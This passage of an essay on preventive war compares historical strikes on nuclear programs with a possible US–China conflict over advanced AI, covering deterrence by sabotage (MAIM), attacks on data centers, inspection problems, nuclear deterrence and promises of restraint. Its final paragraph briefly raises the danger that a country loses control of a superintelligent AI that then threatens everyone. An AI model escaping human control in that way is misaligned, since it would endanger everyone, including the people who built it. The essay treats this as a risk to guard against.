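The prospects of the attack make a larger difference. Eight of the ten attackers thought an attack was feasible and that they could tolerate the retaliation. None of the states that held back was confident of both. The most useful comparisons involve the same two countries at different times, because much else about the rivalry stays the same. Israel already feared Egypt's Czech arms deal in late 1955, but attacked only after it had French weapons and two allies. It feared Iran's nuclear program in both 2012 and 2025, but held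 back in 2012, when Hezbollah could still have done great damage to Israeli cities.

Alternatives seem to matter about as much. Seven of the eight states that held back had another policy they thought could work, and none of the attackers was equally confident in one. This column is the easiest to get wrong, because once a historian knows that a state chose deterrence or diplomacy, those policies tend to look more promising than they did at the time. Governments also differ in what they will accept as an alternative. Inspectors were working in Iraq in 2003, and more talks with Iran were scheduled in 2026, but the attackers were not satisfied with what either could achieve.

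Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* suggests limited containment as a policy between trust and war. In his model, a declining state does not know whether its rival's interests conflict with its own. If the declining state relies on trust, even a hostile rival has reason to behave well until it is strong. Limited containment reduces the reward for such deception, so good behavior is better evidence of the rival's intentions. That could make waiting safer, but only if containment does not provoke the rival.

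Japan in 1941 fits the pattern worst, since its leaders attacked with little confidence of winning a long war. Germany in 1914 is a milder exception, since Moltke expected a general war to be disastrous for Europe. Governments seem more willing to fight despite poor prospects when they are equally pessimistic about peace.

The attack on Iran in February 2026 is a different kind of exception, because the nuclear threat had shrunk since June 2025. The hope of overthrowing a government that seemed weak helps explain the scale of the war.

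In 2007 Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about the reactor in Syria, but they made opposite decisions about whether to attack it. The reactor was a much greater danger to Israel, which helps explain the difference.

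## What do these cases imply about conflict over advanced AI?

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published a report on what would follow if the United States or China built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stokes works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His options for stopping China from building AGI first include bombing the data centers that train and run its AI, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless. Stokes admits that strikes could lead to all-out war, as 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, replied that China should treat any such strikes as a declaration of war and hit targets in the United States.

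Stokes's reasoning resembles Israel's before Osirak, but other writers draw different lessons from the same history. They also mean different things by AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Karl Mueller, their colleague at the research institute RAND, also requires that the AI be able to improve itself. Fearon uses the term for everything from current systems to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because people have based predictions about war on all of them. Mueller's and Fearon's essays both appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

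### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal comes from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. In 2025 they argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project, covertly if possible and by force if necessary, rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Since every government knows this, in their view, none should dare to try for a monopoly. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

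Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the same logic as Debs and Monteiro's model of arming, so it works only if states can see each other's AI programs and believe each other's threats to sabotage them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
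- China then sabotages American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage will hold back an American bid for superintelligence. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. That outcome might fall short of war, because the sabotage might consist only of cyberattacks. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM works under conditions close to those under which it ends in a serious conflict.

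*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early RAND critique of MAIM. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes and extends it. Mazarr argues that the threat to attack is not credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack. He expects that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and that a side expecting an attack would have reason to reach superintelligence before the attack came. Mazarr adds that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

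Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that a state could show what it will not tolerate by starting with minor sabotage. Iran kept its enrichment below weapons grade and Israel attacked anyway, which counts against the first point. A government gains little from restraint if it cannot tell which step will bring an attack.

Burdette and Demelash analyze the risk of preventive war over AGI using four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These are close to Levy's hypotheses. Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for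 Advanced AI*, they apply this comparison to preventive attacks in general, including those well short of war.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a state that already had AGI would know its value and might have better means of attack, while a state that was behind would be acting on a forecast. Schub's finding that very unequal pairs of states are more dangerous is consistent with this. The American nuclear monopoly is a counterexample, since the United States let the Soviet Union end it in 1949. But the Harmon committee doubted that the bombs then available could defeat the Soviet Union, and a country with AGI might be more confident of winning.

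### How large and sudden would the shift be?

For people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly, the closest precedent is a country's first nuclear weapon. They think AI could soon do most of the work of improving AI, so that each generation builds a better successor in less time. A small lead could then become enormous within months or years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI engineers' heavy use of AI coding agents may be an early stage of this process.

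A nuclear test happens on a particular day, and German planners in 1914 could name 1917 as the year their war plan would fail, but nobody can give a similar date for AGI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design has to be funded, manufactured and adopted by military organizations before it changes what an army can do. That delay would be much shorter for cyberattacks, because the product is itself software.

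If the shift in power is gradual, America's overtaking of Britain is a better precedent. Britain adapted to a very large shift over several decades. It also had more urgent rivals in Europe and did not expect the United States to threaten its survival. Neither condition clearly holds for China and the United States today.

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more than what it can do. Japan's leaders in 1941 chose a war they doubted they could win because they thought peace would ruin them, and he thinks Chinese leaders might feel the same if they expected to lose the AGI race decisively. That expectation could cause a war even if it were wrong.

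President Trump seems to expect a great deal from AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. They also cite a September 2026 New York Times report whose headline gives his view that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. A leader who doubts that AI will escape control may still think it will decide which country dominates, and the second belief creates a preventive motive. But Trump's slogans are weak evidence of what he would risk to stay ahead.

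Chinese officials seem to see less urgency. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese thinking agree that experts there don't expect China to face a decisive disadvantage soon. These experts reportedly see the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it. This is among the best reasons to doubt that a war over AI is close, but it relies on outsiders' readings of Chinese views, and those views could change quickly.

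Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its military power. He admits that the US government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to investors. Clark argues that if AI really will transform the balance of power, telling leaders so may make them more willing to attack, but few people would want to keep them ignorant.

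### Could a rival see it coming?

Outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images and other public data, but it is much harder to learn from a distance what the data center is running. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects this problem to grow as companies keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer, though a few spies inside the leading project would help a great deal.

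Computing capacity is also a poor guide to who is ahead. China has less than the United States, as Delaney notes, but Stokes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American models lead Chinese ones by only "months," according to 华侨网. A Chinese leader who looked only at data centers might conclude that China was falling hopelessly behind, much as Japan's navy did when it projected American shipbuilding, and might overlook a close race between models that gives China a good reason to wait.

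American intelligence made a comparable mistake about China's first bomb, when analysts could see the nuclear sites but misjudged what they were producing. Yet a uranium plant has few other uses, while a data center can switch from serving ordinary customers to training a military system from one month to the next.

AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear programs. In the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that states accepted nuclear inspectors because a visit to a reactor revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would expose military and business secrets. If governments refuse inspection, each will have to guess what the other is hiding, as the United States did with Iraq before 2003.

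Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, unclear period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, answers that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed, since rivals racing quickly in secret would have even less time to correct their mistakes. But knowing what a rival is building doesn't always prevent war. In 1914, German generals used their knowledge of Russia's arms program to argue for war.

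### Could a strike set back software and scattered computers?

In 1981 Israel could stop Iraq's plutonium project by destroying one building. Iran in 2025 is a better comparison for conflict over advanced AI, because the strikes wrecked its known enrichment plants but apparently left its most valuable uranium underground.

An attacker would find the AI industry of either superpower even harder to destroy. Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets resembles the Joint Chiefs' doubts in 1963 about bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons alone. Delaney thinks computing power is still very centralized and fairly easy to damage. Both could be right if a few very large sites do most of the training of the newest models, while hundreds of others could keep existing models running and take over part of the training. In that case, an attack on the largest sites would delay the next model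 without disabling the industry.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war to destroy data centers.

The comparison with nuclear programs fails most clearly for software. Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is a physical stockpile that nobody can duplicate, whereas the owner of a trained model can copy its files and keep them in several countries. Running the model on a large scale still requires chips, so destroying hardware would limit what a country could do with its AI. But the country would keep what it had learned, as Iraq's scientists did after Osirak.

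In passages that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash conclude that if AGI depends on huge amounts of computing, countries can make an attack less tempting by building data centers that are dispersed, protected and able to replace one another. Such data centers would be more expensive and less efficient, and a private company has little reason to build them unless it expects an attack.

### How fast could the target rebuild?

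Syria was too poor and too dependent on North Korea to replace its reactor easily. The United States and China have the two largest economies and could rebuild after a strike with their own money and engineers. In this respect they look more like the United States of the 1890s, whose industry could soon have replaced any battleships that Britain sank.

The faster a country's computing capacity grows, the less an attack delays it. By a rough calculation, if capacity doubles every year and growth resumes immediately after an attack, destroying half of it sets the country back one year, and destroying nine-tenths sets it back about 3.3 years. To cause the six-month delay in Delaney's second claim, an attacker would have to destroy about 29 percent. The true delay could be shorter, because algorithms and staff would survive, or longer if the country could not get new chips. China would have more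 trouble getting them, because American export controls limit its access to the most advanced ones.

The value of a delay also depends on who is ahead. If one country leads by a few months, a one-year setback to the leader would put its rival in front, while the same setback to the rival would only lengthen the lead. The country behind could therefore gain more from a successful attack, even though Burdette and Demelash think a country with a monopoly would be more likely to make one. Mueller notes that this weakens the threat to retaliate in kind. A state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry if it could do worse damage to the leader's.

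But the target would probably rebuild out of sight, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after Osirak. Delaney expects that it might move its AI development to protected underground sites or divide the training among many places. Its government would probably take closer control and tell the world less. A country rebuilding in a hurry would also have less patience for safety testing, and its rival would know less about what it was testing.

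### Would nuclear weapons prevent an attack?

None of the ten attackers in the historical comparison struck a country that had nuclear weapons. The nearest case is the Soviet threat to China in 1969, which may have been a bluff. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which is probably the most important difference between a large open strike on either of them and the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran.

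In the bargaining model, with the earlier discount factor of 0.9, even a state that is certain to win would prefer some deal to war if its losses from fighting would exceed nine-tenths of what is at stake in every later period. A nuclear war could easily cause losses that large. The exception is a government that expects to be destroyed if it loses the race, because peace then looks as bad as war. Burdette and Demelash describe this case in a passage that Clark quotes, saying that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought both that their enemies would soon have them at their mercy and that they could use force without starting a general war.

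Fearon doubts that AGI could leave a nuclear power unable to deter its rivals. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense against them. A disarming attack involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The rival could also respond by hiding its forces better, adding decoys or finding new ways to deliver its weapons. Russia developed a long-range nuclear torpedo partly because it worried about American missile defenses.

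Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States. Despite its superior wealth and weapons, the United States has not been able to overthrow North Korea's government or make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that a country made much richer by AGI would still face the same obstacle.

This seems to conflict with Fearon's own 1995 theory, in which a declining state fears bad peace terms rather than an invasion. He answers that nuclear weapons also limit how bad those terms can be. A government can resist demands on vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war, so a shift in strength from AGI would change bargaining power less than an equally large shift in conventional strength once did. He allows that AGI could still help a country take territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American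 forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Others are less sure that deterrence will hold. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the system that has kept the superpowers from fighting each other. Delaney gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, but one reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent. Fearon has the stronger case on present evidence, because he names specific obstacles an attacker would have to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

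Nuclear weapons are least useful for deterring small or secret attacks. A government would not plausibly start a nuclear war over a ruined training run, and it might not know who was responsible. The best precedent is the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and few good ways to respond. The United States and China could retaliate in many more ways, and neither could be sure where the other would stop.

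Better security could make the problem worse by stopping the attacks least likely to cause a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may soon find and repair software flaws so well that secret sabotage stops working. A state that relied on MAIM could then threaten only missile attacks, the most dangerous option.

### Promising not to use the advantage

If a government fears what its rival will do with AGI, the rival could try to reassure it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it able to. They see two main difficulties. First, a country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may suffer little for breaking it once it has become vastly more powerful. Second, intentions can change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who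 hold it.

Iran's experience shows how serious the second difficulty is. A new American president abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the United States later attacked Iran during negotiations. Chinese leaders would have to decide how much to trust an American promise about AI after that, and the United States would have similar doubts about China.

Patell and Guest think that restraint becomes more practical when rivals are uncertain, because it does not have to remove every doubt. In an example with invented numbers, Chinese leaders might see a 50 percent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then try to destroy their government. Together these put the danger at 15 percent. If they would risk a war only above 10 percent, the United States would only have to convince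 them that the chance of it trying to destroy their government was one-third. The United States could also gain by waiting, since China might expect to catch up.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He doesn't expect the promise to be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued American investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, so that neither an attack on AI facilities nor a hostile use of AI could do decisive damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

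This approach fits the historical record better than MAIM does. The United States tolerated Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons partly because it had other ways to protect itself, and most of the states that held back from attacking thought they did too. Some defensive measures would still conflict with reassuring rivals. Mueller notes that a country cannot both make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and leave it vulnerable in order to calm its rivals.

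Rendall and colleagues add a danger that the historical cases lack. A country might lose control of a superintelligent AI, which could then threaten everyone, including the country that built it. A rival could therefore want to stop an AI project even if it completely trusted the government behind it, and promises of good intentions would not remove that motive. But both governments would have reason to prevent such an accident, whereas Sparta and Athens had no shared interest in preventing Athens's growth. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards when they met in May 2026, and in early September their governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, according to 蕃新聞.
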